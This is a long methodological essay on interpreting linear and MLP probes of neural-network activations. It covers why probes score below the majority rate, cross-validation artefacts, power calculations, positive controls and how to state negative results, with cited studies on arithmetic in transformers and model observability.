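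Even so, the scores make the staged calculation look plausible, with the answer tokens reading a quotient already computed at the D token. To test this, the researchers blocked the answer tokens' attention to the D token at selected layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 2 to 9 reduced it only to 91%. Adding layer 1 reduced it to 35%. The answer tokens depended mainly on what they read in the early layers, before the layer where the quotients were most decodable. But the quotients were already fairly decodable by then, so this result alone doesn't rule out that the answer tokens used them.

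Patching gave a clearer result. In a transformer, each token supplies keys, which determine how much other tokens attend to it, and values, which those tokens then receive. Darade and Thorat replaced the D token's keys and values with those from a second prompt, the donor, but only in the attention computed for the answer tokens. The donor differed from the original prompt in one of the three inputs and had a different correct answer.

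| Input that differs in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the original prompt asks for the digit of 500 at position 1 in base 16, and the donor prompt asks the same about 300. The quotients are 31.25 and 18.75, and the answers are 15 and 2. If the answer tokens had relied on the quotient at the D token, patching in the donor's activation there should have changed the answer from 15 to 2. Such patches never changed the answer. Linear probes could decode quotients at the D token, but the answer tokens used only the digit position from it.

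A search for the attention connections that matter gave consistent results. Keeping about a fifth of the candidate connections preserved 93.4% accuracy, and in the connections that all three networks shared, N, B and D reached the answer tokens by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the answer tokens, where the network may still compute a quotient. Their result therefore rules out one route for the staged calculation, but not the calculation itself.

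### The probe's weights and the network's

A probe learns its own weights, which may differ from those the network uses. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers to tell whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1 from 128 of its Frobenius traces. For a prime p, the trace a_p is the difference between p + 1 and the number of points on the curve modulo p. The networks were right about 99% of the time.

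Konda first ruled out near-duplicates as the explanation for the high accuracy. Different curves can have identical traces and ranks, and 60% of the test curves matched a training curve in this way. For the 16% with neither such a match nor a more loosely related curve in the training set, accuracy was still 98.9%.

In one representative network, a logistic probe on the 20 most informative of 512 neurons in the last layer had an AUROC of 0.992. Applying the network's own output weights to 20 neurons gave 0.956. Konda's abstract describes these as the same neurons, but in the analysis, the neurons for the lower score were chosen by the size of their output weights. The ten with the largest output weights are all outside the probe's 20. The gap therefore partly reflects different neurons as well as different weights. The whole network had an AUROC of at least 0.999, so it evidently used many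 more than 20 neurons.

The Mestre–Nagao sum, a known formula, provides a raw-input baseline for the score of 0.992. It adds up the traces at primes, each with a weight proportional to log p / p, and separates the ranks with an AUROC of about 0.95. A linear probe on the traces would be a stricter baseline, because its weights would be fitted to the data. The best evidence about the network's method comes from one neuron, whose input to the ReLU was close to a weighted sum of the traces. The weights in that sum had a correlation of 0.95 with those in the formula.

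The difference between a probe's weights and the network's also affects interventions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares linear regression probes with and without an L2 penalty. Probes without a penalty decoded the target, but editing activations along their directions did not have the predicted effect, even in a small transformer where the probe had every possible example. When the researchers chose the penalty by testing such edits, the edits mostly had the predicted effect, and the activations varied a lot along those probes' directions. An unpenalised probe can put large weights on tiny variations that the network may ignore, which could explain the difference.

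When an edit along a probe's direction fails, as in Dalton's test of carries, the direction may be poor and the network may still use the feature. Darade and Thorat also used probes without a penalty, but their patches did not rely on the probes' directions. Researchers who choose the penalty by trying edits should run the final intervention on new examples.

According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe*, deleting a single direction, such as the one a probe uses, doesn't test whether the network needs the feature. The feature may survive in other directions of the activation, and training a new probe after the deletion can show whether it does.

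Edits to the activations also need controls, because a large enough edit can change the output regardless of its direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* therefore repeats its edits on randomly chosen components and checks that the model's output stays coherent.

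## Why do some probes score below the majority rate?

A probe with zero weights can guess the majority class every time, whatever the activations contain. So if a probe reliably scores below the majority rate, the cause is in the fitting or the scoring, and it has to be found before the score can be used as evidence about what the network encodes. There are at least six possible causes, and several can affect the same study.

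### Class weights

Class weights remove the reward for favouring the most common class, which is why the probe for multiples of 10 scored 69.1% against a majority rate of 90%. The effect can be more severe with more classes. Suppose the target is one of ten digits, where one digit makes up 28% of the examples and the others 8% each. A class-weighted probe that cannot tell the digits apart predicts each about equally often and scores about 10%. A probe that correctly labels a quarter of the examples of every digit scores 25%, which is two and a half times as high but still below the majority rate of 28%.

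### Too few training examples

A linear probe with more coordinates than examples can fit any labels, including noise, by Cover's result. On new examples, it may then predict each class in proportion to its share, as a probe that memorises shuffled labels does. With a 70:30 split, its expected accuracy is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, or 12 points below the majority rate. A stronger penalty on the weights would raise its accuracy towards 70%.

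If the two classes are equally common, the same calculation gives 50% no matter how often the probe predicts each class, so overfitting alone can't explain a probe that reliably scores below 50%.

### A shift in class shares

A probe can score below the majority rate when the most common class in its training set is rare in the test set. For example, a probe might be trained on one-digit sums to predict whether a sum needs any carry, then tested on three-digit sums. Two random digits sum to 9 or less 55% of the time, so most one-digit sums need no carry, but only 0.55³, or 17%, of three-digit sums need none. If the probe learned only how common each class was in training, it would always answer "no carry" and score 17% on the test set, where the majority rate is 83%.

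The activations can shift too. Mendi and Bent found that a probe trained on short reconstructed excerpts performed near chance on complete conversations, although probes trained on the complete conversations showed much the same pattern as before.

### Poor convergence

A probe can score below the majority rate if its solver stops too early. Suppose 90 of 100 training examples have label 1, and the activation is a single uninformative number, either 100 or −100. By chance, 43 of the 50 examples at 100 have label 1, as do 47 of the 50 at −100. For a logistic probe starting from zero, the gradient of the average loss is 4 for the weight and −0.4 for the intercept. After one step of gradient descent, the probe predicts 0 for every example at 100 and 1 for every example at −100, so it gets 54 of the 100 right, while always guessing 1 would get 90.

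The inputs are so large that gradient descent needs tiny steps to keep the weight stable. With a step size of 0.0004, the weight settles almost immediately at −0.0016, which contributes −0.16 or 0.16 to the score. The intercept rises by 0.00016 per step, so it needs about 1,000 steps to outweigh this noise. Until then, the probe predicts 0 for every example with an input of 100, and its accuracy on new data is 50%. If the researcher standardises the inputs to 1 and −1 and uses a step size of 1, the probe predicts 1 for every example after one step, and its accuracy is 90%.

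Most researchers use faster solvers, but these can also converge slowly. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), which probes language models for hallucinations in mixed Hindi and English, standardises the models' activations because L-BFGS, a common solver for logistic regression, otherwise converges extremely slowly.

### Test-set noise

Some probes score below the majority rate by chance. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* calculates that with 200 test examples and two equal classes, accuracy must exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level. By symmetry, a score must fall below 44% to be significantly low. Chance scores vary more in smaller datasets. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites simulations in which two-class classifiers reached 70% accuracy on uninformative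 labels.

Averaging over several splits of the same data doesn't remove the problem. In brain-imaging data, *Cross-validation failure* (2017) found about a 5% chance that a cross-validated accuracy was at least 10 points too low, and the same chance that it was at least 10 points too high.

### Dependence between training and test sets

When a researcher splits a fixed dataset, whatever goes into the test set is missing from the training set. The extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all examples but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every example. Suppose a dataset has 100 even and 100 odd permutations. If the held-out permutation is even, the training set contains 99 even and 100 odd ones, so the majority guess is "odd", which is wrong. The guess is also wrong when the held-out permutation is odd, so majority guessing scores 0%, although the same rule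 would get 50% on fresh permutations.

Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, gives this example with 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. He points out that the score is the same in every fold, so its standard deviation is zero and the estimate looks stable. Ordinary splits also lower the score, but by less. When Kohavi trained on two thirds of the irises and tested on the rest, majority guessing averaged 21.7% instead of 33.3%.

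In an online discussion, an interpretability researcher described shuffling the weights of the language model LLaMA-2-13B and training linear probes on its activations to predict whether statements about cities were true. Some probes scored well below 50%. Another participant objected that any reasonable probe should score at least 50% on a yes/no question.

They attributed the low scores to the train-test split. Each of two sets had 1,500 statements, 80% of which went into training. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If all five true statements and three false ones land in the training set, a probe may learn that "India" means true. It would then get the two remaining statements wrong, since both are false. A probe that used only the country would average 28% on such groups of ten, counting ties as coin flips. With 1,000 statements per country, it would average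 about 47.5%.

The researcher then repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs, and the scores far below 50% disappeared. This fits the explanation, though the inputs had also changed from statements about cities to randomly generated text. Another proposed remedy was to draw the training and test sets independently, with replacement, from the full dataset. That removes the negative correlation but lets some examples appear in both sets.

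Probes are especially prone to scoring below the majority rate on complete sets of mathematical objects. For example, we can write each of the 120 permutations of five elements as a 5×5 grid with a 1 in row i, column j if the permutation sends i to j. Each cell contains a 1 for 12 even and 12 odd permutations, so the best logistic-regression probe for parity on the whole set outputs ½ for every permutation. If we leave out one permutation and refit the probe, the other 119 are no longer balanced, so the probe can lower its total loss on them. But ½ everywhere was the best fit to all 120, so the loss on the permutation left out must rise by at least as much. The probe therefore gives that permutation's true parity a probability below ½. This is true whichever permutation we leave out, so leave-one-out accuracy is exactly 0%.

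*Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) shows a similar effect on three synthetic datasets. An MLP scored over 90% with few cross-validation folds but fell well below 50% as the number of folds increased, even though more folds leave more data for training.

A probe can score below chance even when the classes are balanced in every fold, because the activations in the training and test sets also depend on the split. *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh et al., 2016) attributes below-chance results in small samples to the class averages. If the average of a class's test examples is above the overall class average, the average of its training examples must be below it. When the two classes are nearly identical, the class with the higher average in training can therefore have the lower average in testing. A blog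 post about the paper illustrates this with 12 examples per class, drawn from normal distributions with means of 0.1 and −0.1. In one fold, a threshold halfway between the training averages classified only one of eight test examples correctly. The post recommends treating such results as a sign of poor performance and looking for errors or increasing statistical power.

AUROC can also fall below its chance level of 0.5 if the researcher pools scores from different folds. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, ran logistic regression with an L2 penalty on random data and got an average AUROC of 0.23. Holding out a positive example leaves slightly fewer positives for training, so that fold's classifier gives slightly lower probabilities. Pooling the folds then ranks positives below negatives. The bias also makes strong penalties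 look worse than they are, which can lead researchers to choose too weak a penalty. Austin and colleagues fix the bias by also removing a random training example of the opposite class, so that every fold trains on the same class proportions. On 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81.

A variable other than the label can cause the same problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a brain scan with four sessions, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two sessions and B in the other two. The signal depends only on the order, with a value of 10 in first trials and 20 in second trials. If a session in which A came first is held out, the signal in the other three averages 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B. The classifier learns that high values mean A, and gets both held-out trials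 wrong. It also gets both wrong when any other session is held out, so accuracy is 0%. Holding out two sessions at a time, one with each order, gives 50%.

Görgen and colleagues recommend finding such problems by running the same analysis on each design variable in place of the recorded data. In their example, using the trial number as input also gives 0% accuracy, which shows that the trial order causes the problem. A probing study can run the same check on prompt format, number length or operand order.

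### The result digits in Olmo-3

Dalton's study of addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct contains probe scores that look good or bad depending on the baseline. Besides the carries into and out of each column, Dalton probed for the column's result digit, both in an early checkpoint, from after supervised fine-tuning, and in the final model. The table shows average accuracies over all 32 layers:

| Target | Token | Uniform chance | Majority rate | Early checkpoint | Final model |
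|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry | End of prompt | 50% | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Incoming carry | Two thirds through reasoning | 50% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Incoming carry | Answer digits | 50% | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Outgoing carry | End of prompt | 50% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Outgoing carry | Two thirds through reasoning | 50% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Outgoing carry | Answer digits | 50% | 54.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% |
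| Result digit | End of prompt | 10% | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |
| Result digit | Two thirds through reasoning | 10% | 25.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

Dalton's figure shows uniform chance as the baseline, so the result-digit probes appear to score about twice the baseline. The paper's table of the same results gives the majority rate, and every average for these probes is below it. The carry probes at the end of the prompt clearly beat both baselines. During the reasoning, they score well above uniform chance but close to the majority rate.

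Several of the six causes could lower the result-digit scores. Dalton used class-balanced weights, which make the majority rate the wrong baseline for raw accuracy. The training sets were also tiny, with 192 problems for the early checkpoint and 125 for the final model, because Dalton excluded responses that didn't finish. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, so a ten-class probe has 40,970 parameters to fit.

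Some probes had even less data, because Dalton trained a separate one for each column. Only the six-digit problems have operand digits in the ten-thousands column, and just 17 of those problems remained in the final model's training set. If all ten digits were equally likely, one or two would typically be missing from 17 examples, and the probe could not learn to predict the missing digits.

The class shares may have shifted between training and test for the early checkpoint. A third of its training problems had two digits, but the table uses only the 116 test problems that both checkpoints completed, and 55% of these have two digits. The remaining causes look less important because Dalton standardised the activations, which helps convergence, and used separate training and test sets balanced by number of carries.

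Noise could account for part of the shortfall. The 116 problems contain 368 operand columns. If the columns were independent and the probe's errors were unrelated to those of the constant guess, the difference between the two accuracies would have a standard error of about 3 points. The 2.4-point gap at the end of the prompt could easily be due to chance. The 5.8-point gap during the reasoning is harder to explain by chance, though the exact standard error is uncertain because the results are averaged over layers and the columns are related.

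Dalton doesn't report balanced accuracy or a permuted-label baseline for these probes, but the published figures are enough to estimate roughly what an uninformative probe would score. If it predicted all digits equally often, it would get 10%. If its predictions followed the class shares, with one digit at 25.2% and the others equally common, it would get about 13%. The probes scored 7 to 10 points above the higher figure, so the activations probably contain some information about the result digit, even though the probes score below the majority rate.

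Some of that information may be about whether the column produces a carry rather than about the digit itself. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9 and 9 sum to 10. Without an incoming carry, someone who knew only whether the column produces a carry could guess 0 if it does and 9 if it doesn't, and be right for 19 pairs. Without that knowledge, no guess is right for more than 10. The totals are the same with an incoming carry. Dalton's probes correctly predicted the outgoing carry only about 72% of the time at the end of the prompt, so this cue would probably explain only part of the score.

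Rerunning the whole procedure with permuted labels would replace the rough estimate with a measured baseline that reflects the small training sets and the class weights. Shuffling result digits only among columns with the same outgoing carry would show whether the probes detect anything beyond the carry. Balanced accuracy, with its known baseline of 10%, would show whether the probes recognise many digits or only a few. Kazei reports a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUROC of 0.944 for the probe that separates refusals from wrong answers, which shows that the probe wasn't simply predicting "wrong" most of the time.

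Dalton concludes only that there is no evidence that a single linear probe *reliably* recovers the result digit at these tokens. That is fair, since 20% accuracy is far from reliable against any baseline. However, these scores don't show that the activations contain no information about the digit.

The carry probes did better, but their directions did not give Dalton control over the answer. The steering test moved an activation h along the probe's unit direction u until its projection matched the average for the opposite carry:

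h′ = h + (μ − h·u)u

where μ is that average. For comparison, Dalton made equally large moves along three random directions at right angles to u, on the same 73 problems.

Relative to these controls, steering changed the log-ratio of the probability of the opposite-carry answer to that of the original answer by 0.004 in the early checkpoint and −0.002 in the final model. A change of 0.004 multiplies the ratio by 1.004, and both confidence intervals include zero. Each edit changed only one token at one layer. The small training sets may also matter, because with so few examples in 4,096 dimensions, a probe's direction can be mostly noise even when its test accuracy is over 70%.

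### Finding the cause

When a probe scores below the majority rate, it makes sense to check the cheapest explanations first:

1. **Recompute the baseline.** Take the commonest class in the training labels and score that constant guess on exactly the same test examples as the probe. If it also falls short of the test set's majority rate, the class shares differ between the two sets.
2. **Check the size of the gap.** Compare the probe with the constant guess in a paired test. If the gap could be luck, get more test examples before looking for other causes.
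3. **Look for class weights or resampling.** If the researcher used either, compare balanced accuracy with 1/k, or retrain on the natural frequencies.
4. **Compare the training loss with the label entropy of the training set.** Without class weights, a converged probe with an unpenalised intercept can't have a higher cross-entropy than the constant guess. If it does, standardise the activations and run the solver for longer.
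5. **Compare training and test scores.** A nearly perfect training score with a poor test score points to overfitting. Strengthen the penalty, or generate more training examples, which is usually cheap for a mathematical feature.
6. **Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels.** If the shuffled scores are just as low, the procedure produces low scores even when there is nothing to find. If they centre on the expected level and only the true labels score lower, look for swapped labels or a variable that is unbalanced within the splits.
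7. **Test on newly generated examples.** Draw them independently of the training set, without forcing the two sets to add up to a fixed total. If the score returns to the majority rate or rises above it, the original split was at fault.

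## When is a failed probe evidence that the feature is absent?

Suppose a researcher has checked the fitting and scoring, and probes for the carry c(2) still don't beat the right baseline at any layer. This makes it less likely that the network represents the carry, because the probes would probably have found it if it were there. How much less likely depends on how probable their success would have been if the network did represent the carry.

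### How far belief should fall

Let p be the researcher's belief, before the experiment, that the feature is decodable. The power is the probability that the probe succeeds if it is, and f is the probability that the probe succeeds by luck if it isn't. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(decodable | failure) = p(1 − power) / [p(1 − power) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With even odds at the start and f = 5%, the results are:

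| Power | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 95% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 30% | 42% | 86% |

A weak experiment can still produce a convincing success, but its failures mean little.

The power must account for the chance that the probe is the wrong kind. Suppose the researcher thinks that if a network represents the carry, there is a 60% chance that it does so linearly. A linear probe would succeed 90% of the time if the representation is linear, but only 5% of the time if it takes any other form. The overall power is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%, so a failure lowers the researcher's belief that the network represents the carry only from 50% to 32%.

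The conclusion also depends on p, the probability that the feature is present, as judged before running the probe. If the network's answers are right only when it computes the carry correctly, and they are nearly always right, p might be 99%. Even with 90% power, a failed probe lowers that probability only to 91%, and the most likely explanation is a fault in the probe or a poor choice of layer or token.

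Probe failures at 12 layers are weaker evidence than 12 independent failures would be, because activations in neighbouring layers are similar and an unsuitable label can fail at every layer, as "black" and "white" did in Othello.

### Calculating the power

Take 400 test items with a majority rate of 60%. The standard error of a 60% accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 2.45 points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a score above 60 + 1.645 × 2.45 = 64.0%. For an 80% chance of passing, the probe's true accuracy a must be 0.84 standard errors above that:

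a − 0.84 √(a(1 − a)/400) = 0.640,

which gives a ≈ 66%. A probe with a true accuracy of 62% would pass only about 20% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 3,700 test items. If the researcher tests 12 layers and divides the 5% among them, the accuracy needed at any one layer rises from 66% to about 68%.

This calculation treats the majority rate as known. In a paired test, power also depends on how often the probe's answer differs from the majority guess. If the probe's true accuracy is six points above the baseline, the test would detect the lead about 99% of the time when the answers differ on 10% of items, but only 71% of the time when they differ on 30%.

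The choice of score can matter more than the number of test items. The earlier probe for multiples of 10 had a true accuracy of 90.1%, against a majority rate of 90%, and an AUROC of 0.76. With 1,000 test numbers, comparing its accuracy with the majority rate would detect an improvement less than 15% of the time, while comparing its AUROC with chance would almost always detect one.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, turn the standard error of AUROC into a budget for test items. With equal classes, a 5% test and 80% power, it is about

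n = 2.06 / (AUROC − ½)²,

or 206 items for an AUROC of 0.60 and about 820 for 0.55. They recommend roughly doubling the budget if the score pools several cross-validation folds, because pooled scores vary more.

They also consider features that show up in only a share α of the inputs. Suppose the probe separates the classes perfectly on those inputs and gives all the others the same middling score, apart from noise. A random positive then outranks a random negative unless neither shows the feature, in which case the comparison is a coin flip. So the highest possible AUROC is

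1 − (1 − α)²/2.

Hai and Li tested this on six language models with sentences that did or didn't mention a person's gender, race, religion or age. When every sentence mentioned one, the probes' AUROC was 1.00. When 30% did, it was between 0.67 and 0.73, just under the formula's limit of 0.755. If a network computes a mathematical feature for only 5% of its inputs, the AUROC would be at most 0.549. Detecting this takes about 870 test items, so a failure with 100 would be uninformative. Hai and Li recommend reporting such results as "underpowered".

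The number of training examples determines how good a probe is, and the number of test items determines how precisely we know its accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use a bound from learning theory to estimate how many training examples a probe needs. They calculate that 40,000 examples bring a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates within five points of the best possible accuracy. However, they count the possible probes by multiplying the number of values a weight can take, 2³², by the number of weights, 4,097. The correct count is 2³² to the power 4,097, which raises the requirement to about 73 million examples, far too many to be a useful guide. Their method for choosing the size of the test set is more practical. The researcher runs a small pilot, repeatedly resamples its test results, and estimates power as the share of resamples in which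 McNemar's test is significant, aiming for at least 0.8.

After a probe fails, it also helps to report an upper limit on its accuracy. If the probe scores 61% on the 400 items, the one-sided 95% confidence limit is 65%. The researcher can then rule out a higher accuracy for this trained probe, though a probe trained on more data might do better.

### Absent for which probe?

In one sense, the carry is almost never absent, because any activation that determines the digits also determines the carry. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove more generally that activations contain exactly as much information about any label as the input does, provided that different inputs give different activations. This condition usually holds, because two vectors of hundreds of real numbers are rarely identical.

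A probe can't show that this kind of information is absent. If H is the label entropy, the information in the activations is at least

H − (the probe's cross-entropy).

A better probe raises the lower limit on how much information the network encodes about the feature. A failed probe leaves that limit near zero, but neither probe sets an upper limit. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argue for using the best probe available, however complex.

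Even powerful probes can miss information. One study estimated how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained, given either the word's activation in the language model BERT or a fixed vector for the word that ignores its context. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 MLPs and kept the best. In principle the activation determines the word, so it should leave no more uncertainty than the fixed vector. But the estimate was higher for the activations in six of the 11 languages, including Turkish, where it was 0.36 bits against 0.23 for the fixed vector.

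Xu and colleagues make absence testable by fixing the family of probes, V. The usable information in an activation h about a label y is

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h),

where H_V(y | h) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach, and H_V(y) is the lowest for probes that ignore h. If V contains every function, this is the ordinary information that Pimentel and colleagues discuss. With a smaller V, it can be close to zero even when the ordinary information is complete. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which determines the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decryption creates usable information, and a network's layers can do the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* makes the same point about highly nonlinear encodings (2026), such as the "country" feature in BlueDot's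 puzzle network.

Data can also establish an upper limit on usable information. For linear probes with bounded weights and activations, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information from N examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A large enough experiment can therefore support the claim that linear probes can extract almost nothing about the carry here.

### Which probes are worth ruling out?

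A failed linear probe can be informative even when a stronger probe finds the feature. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) traces the preference for linear probes to the network's final layer, which is linear and so can only use information in that form. The paper itself proposes that a probe should mirror the component that could use the information. In a transformer, an attention head passes on information from other tokens through a linear map, so a failed linear probe is relevant to what a head could pass on. A feed-forward block usually has several times as many hidden units as the activation has coordinates, so it could use a carry that an MLP probe with 64 hidden units can't find.

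Lee and Kondor's argument for polynomial probes gives another reason to choose the probe family carefully. A probe that can use only a few coordinates may fail only because of the choice of coordinates.

*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) argues that the right probe complexity depends on the research goal, which researchers should state. On this view, I_V is a property of both the activations and the chosen probes. If the goal is to build a linear monitor, it is enough to know whether a linear probe works. Testing whether a network computes carries requires considering everything the next layer could do with the activation.

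More flexible probes also need more data. With 300 examples, Hai and Li detected the feature in 69 of 72 settings using linear probes but in only 53 using MLPs. If a linear probe fails, the failure of an MLP is therefore little further evidence that the feature is absent, unless the researcher has shown that the MLP had enough examples to learn from.

### Positive controls

A power calculation assumes that the rest of the procedure works. A positive control tests that assumption by applying the same procedure to a feature known to be in the activations. If the researcher has saved activations from the wrong token or misaligned the labels, the control fails too.

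*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses two such controls in a study of whether language models can report changes made to their own activations. The first is a linear probe, which tests whether a change left a detectable trace. In one Mistral model, the probe was 75% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. The study drops any location where the probe finds almost nothing, because a model's failure to report a change there would be uninformative. The second control is a model trained to report the changes, which tests whether the scoring would detect a successful report.

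The control should be about as hard to find as the target. Recovering the first digit of a number shows that the activations aren't scrambled, but it is weak evidence that the procedure could find a carry. One solution is to plant a signal. For a label y of 0 or 1, the researcher can add

a(2y − 1)u

to every activation, where u is a random unit direction and a sets the strength. Repeating this with different directions and strengths shows how strong a linear signal must be before the procedure finds it 80% of the time. To test an MLP, the researcher can give each example a random bit r and plant r along one direction and the XOR of r and y along another. Each planted bit alone is uninformative about y, but the two together determine it.

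*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) calibrates a negative result with a planted linear signal. The test became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one measured in the real data, so it could easily have missed a real effect of the measured size. The calibration doesn't extend to nonlinear signals.

Positive controls can't replace the power calculation, because a negative result can be uninformative even when the controls pass. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to sound, the controls passed, but 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

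### The observability study

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports an unusually well-supported negative result. The feature is whether a language model predicts a token worse than its confidence suggests, so it isn't a mathematical one.

For each token, Carmichael used linear regression to predict the model's loss from the probability of its top guess and the length of the activation. A token's label was 1 if its loss was higher than predicted. Carmichael then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations. The probe's score was the rank correlation between its output and the loss, controlling for the same two quantities.

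The main comparison uses nine models from the Pythia suite, which share a training procedure and differ mainly in size and shape. Six scored between 0.21 and 0.38. The three with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, which Carmichael calls a collapse. Several checks on the collapsed models support the result:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Other layers | Near 0.10 at every depth |
| Another model with activations of the same size | 0.246 |
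| An early version of the collapsed 1.4-billion-parameter model | 0.314 |
| Shuffled labels, ten times | −0.002 on average, standard deviation 0.036 |
| Tuned MLPs on new text | 0.139 and 0.172, against 0.126 and 0.129 for linear probes |

The two higher scores serve as positive controls because they show that the procedure can find the feature in similar models. The early version is an especially close match because it has the same architecture. But Carmichael recomputed the labels for each version, and the later version makes different errors, so part of the drop could come from labels that are harder to predict.

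In the shuffle test, the real score of 0.106 was higher than all ten shuffled scores and about three standard deviations above their average. Ten shuffles alone can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, but these models most likely contain a small amount of real information. The results support the conclusion that they have much less readable information than the other models, but not that the information is completely absent.

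For the MLPs, Carmichael tried 12 combinations of hidden-layer size, learning rate and training time, chose the best on validation text and scored it on separate test text. Without this tuning, the MLPs would have understated what nonlinear probes can do. An MLP with the linear probe's settings was statistically equivalent to the linear probe across ten models (the 90% interval for the average difference lay within ±0.03). The tuned MLPs beat the linear probes by more than 0.03 in six of the seven healthier models tested.

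Even the tuned MLPs scored below 0.21 on the collapsed models. But the gap between collapsed and healthy models narrowed, because the higher collapsed score, 0.172, is close to the 0.198 of Gemma 3 1B, which Carmichael classes as healthy. The grid also covered only one layer in each collapsed Pythia model, so another layer could still encode the feature nonlinearly.

The study's learning curve contains a warning for anyone who relies on a low score. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose activations have 896 coordinates, the linear probe's score depended on the number of training tokens per coordinate:

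| Training tokens per coordinate | Score |
|---|---|
| 150 to 450 | 0.145 to 0.153 |
| 600 | 0.215 |
| 800 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 0.248 |

The curve is flat up to about 400,000 tokens and then climbs. A researcher who stopped at that point would have seen a stable low score and little variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.005 at the smallest size). Agreement between runs shows that training produces the same probe each time, but training on more data might produce a better one.

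Carmichael writes that the collapsed models stayed collapsed with far more data than this threshold. But at the study's standard 350 tokens per coordinate, the smallest collapsed model would have had about 358,000 tokens, fewer than Qwen had at the end of its flat stretch. Learning curves for the collapsed models would be the most direct check.

The training text can cause a false negative too. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained and tested on web pages scored −0.029, while a probe trained on Wikipedia articles scored 0.191 on the same kind of web text. The information was in the activations, but the first probe had failed to learn it.

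### How to word the conclusion

*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the usual view that a failed linear probe shows only that a property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. A broader conclusion needs more evidence and different wording. For the carry, the options might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
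| Not linearly decodable | Linear probes fail at all the layers and tokens tested, with adequate power and a matched positive control | "Linear probes did not recover c(2) at '=' in any layer. They had an 80% chance of detecting a balanced accuracy of 56%." |
| Not decodable by small MLPs | Tuned MLPs also fail, find a planted nonlinear signal, and have learning curves that stay flat well past the size at which they find it | "MLPs with up to 128 hidden units, trained on up to 200,000 sums, did not recover c(2) either." |
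| Not computed | The network's answers and interventions also point to a method without the feature | "The network probably does not compute c(2), because its answers follow the simpler carry even where the two differ." |

The first two conclusions should name the labels tried, because a probe that fails on one label may still succeed on a related one. Dalton's wording about the result digits is a good example, since it limits the claim to a single linear probe at particular tokens.

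The claim that a feature is not computed is the hardest to support because it is about how the network reaches its answer. A network could compute the carry and use it within one feed-forward block, so no saved activation would contain it in a simple form. It could also compute the carry at a token the researcher didn't probe.

The network's mistakes can provide the missing evidence. The one-layer model that answered 0901 to 555+446 failed to carry into the hundreds column. In that sum, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units produce a carry. If a network made this mistake on nearly all such sums and got other sums right, it would behave as if it computed only the simpler carry. Together with failed probes for c(2) and successful probes for the simpler carry, that would be good evidence that it doesn't compute the true carry. If the network instead got these sums right, its activations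 would have to contain the necessary information by the time it wrote the hundreds digit, and the next step would be to probe the activations at that point.
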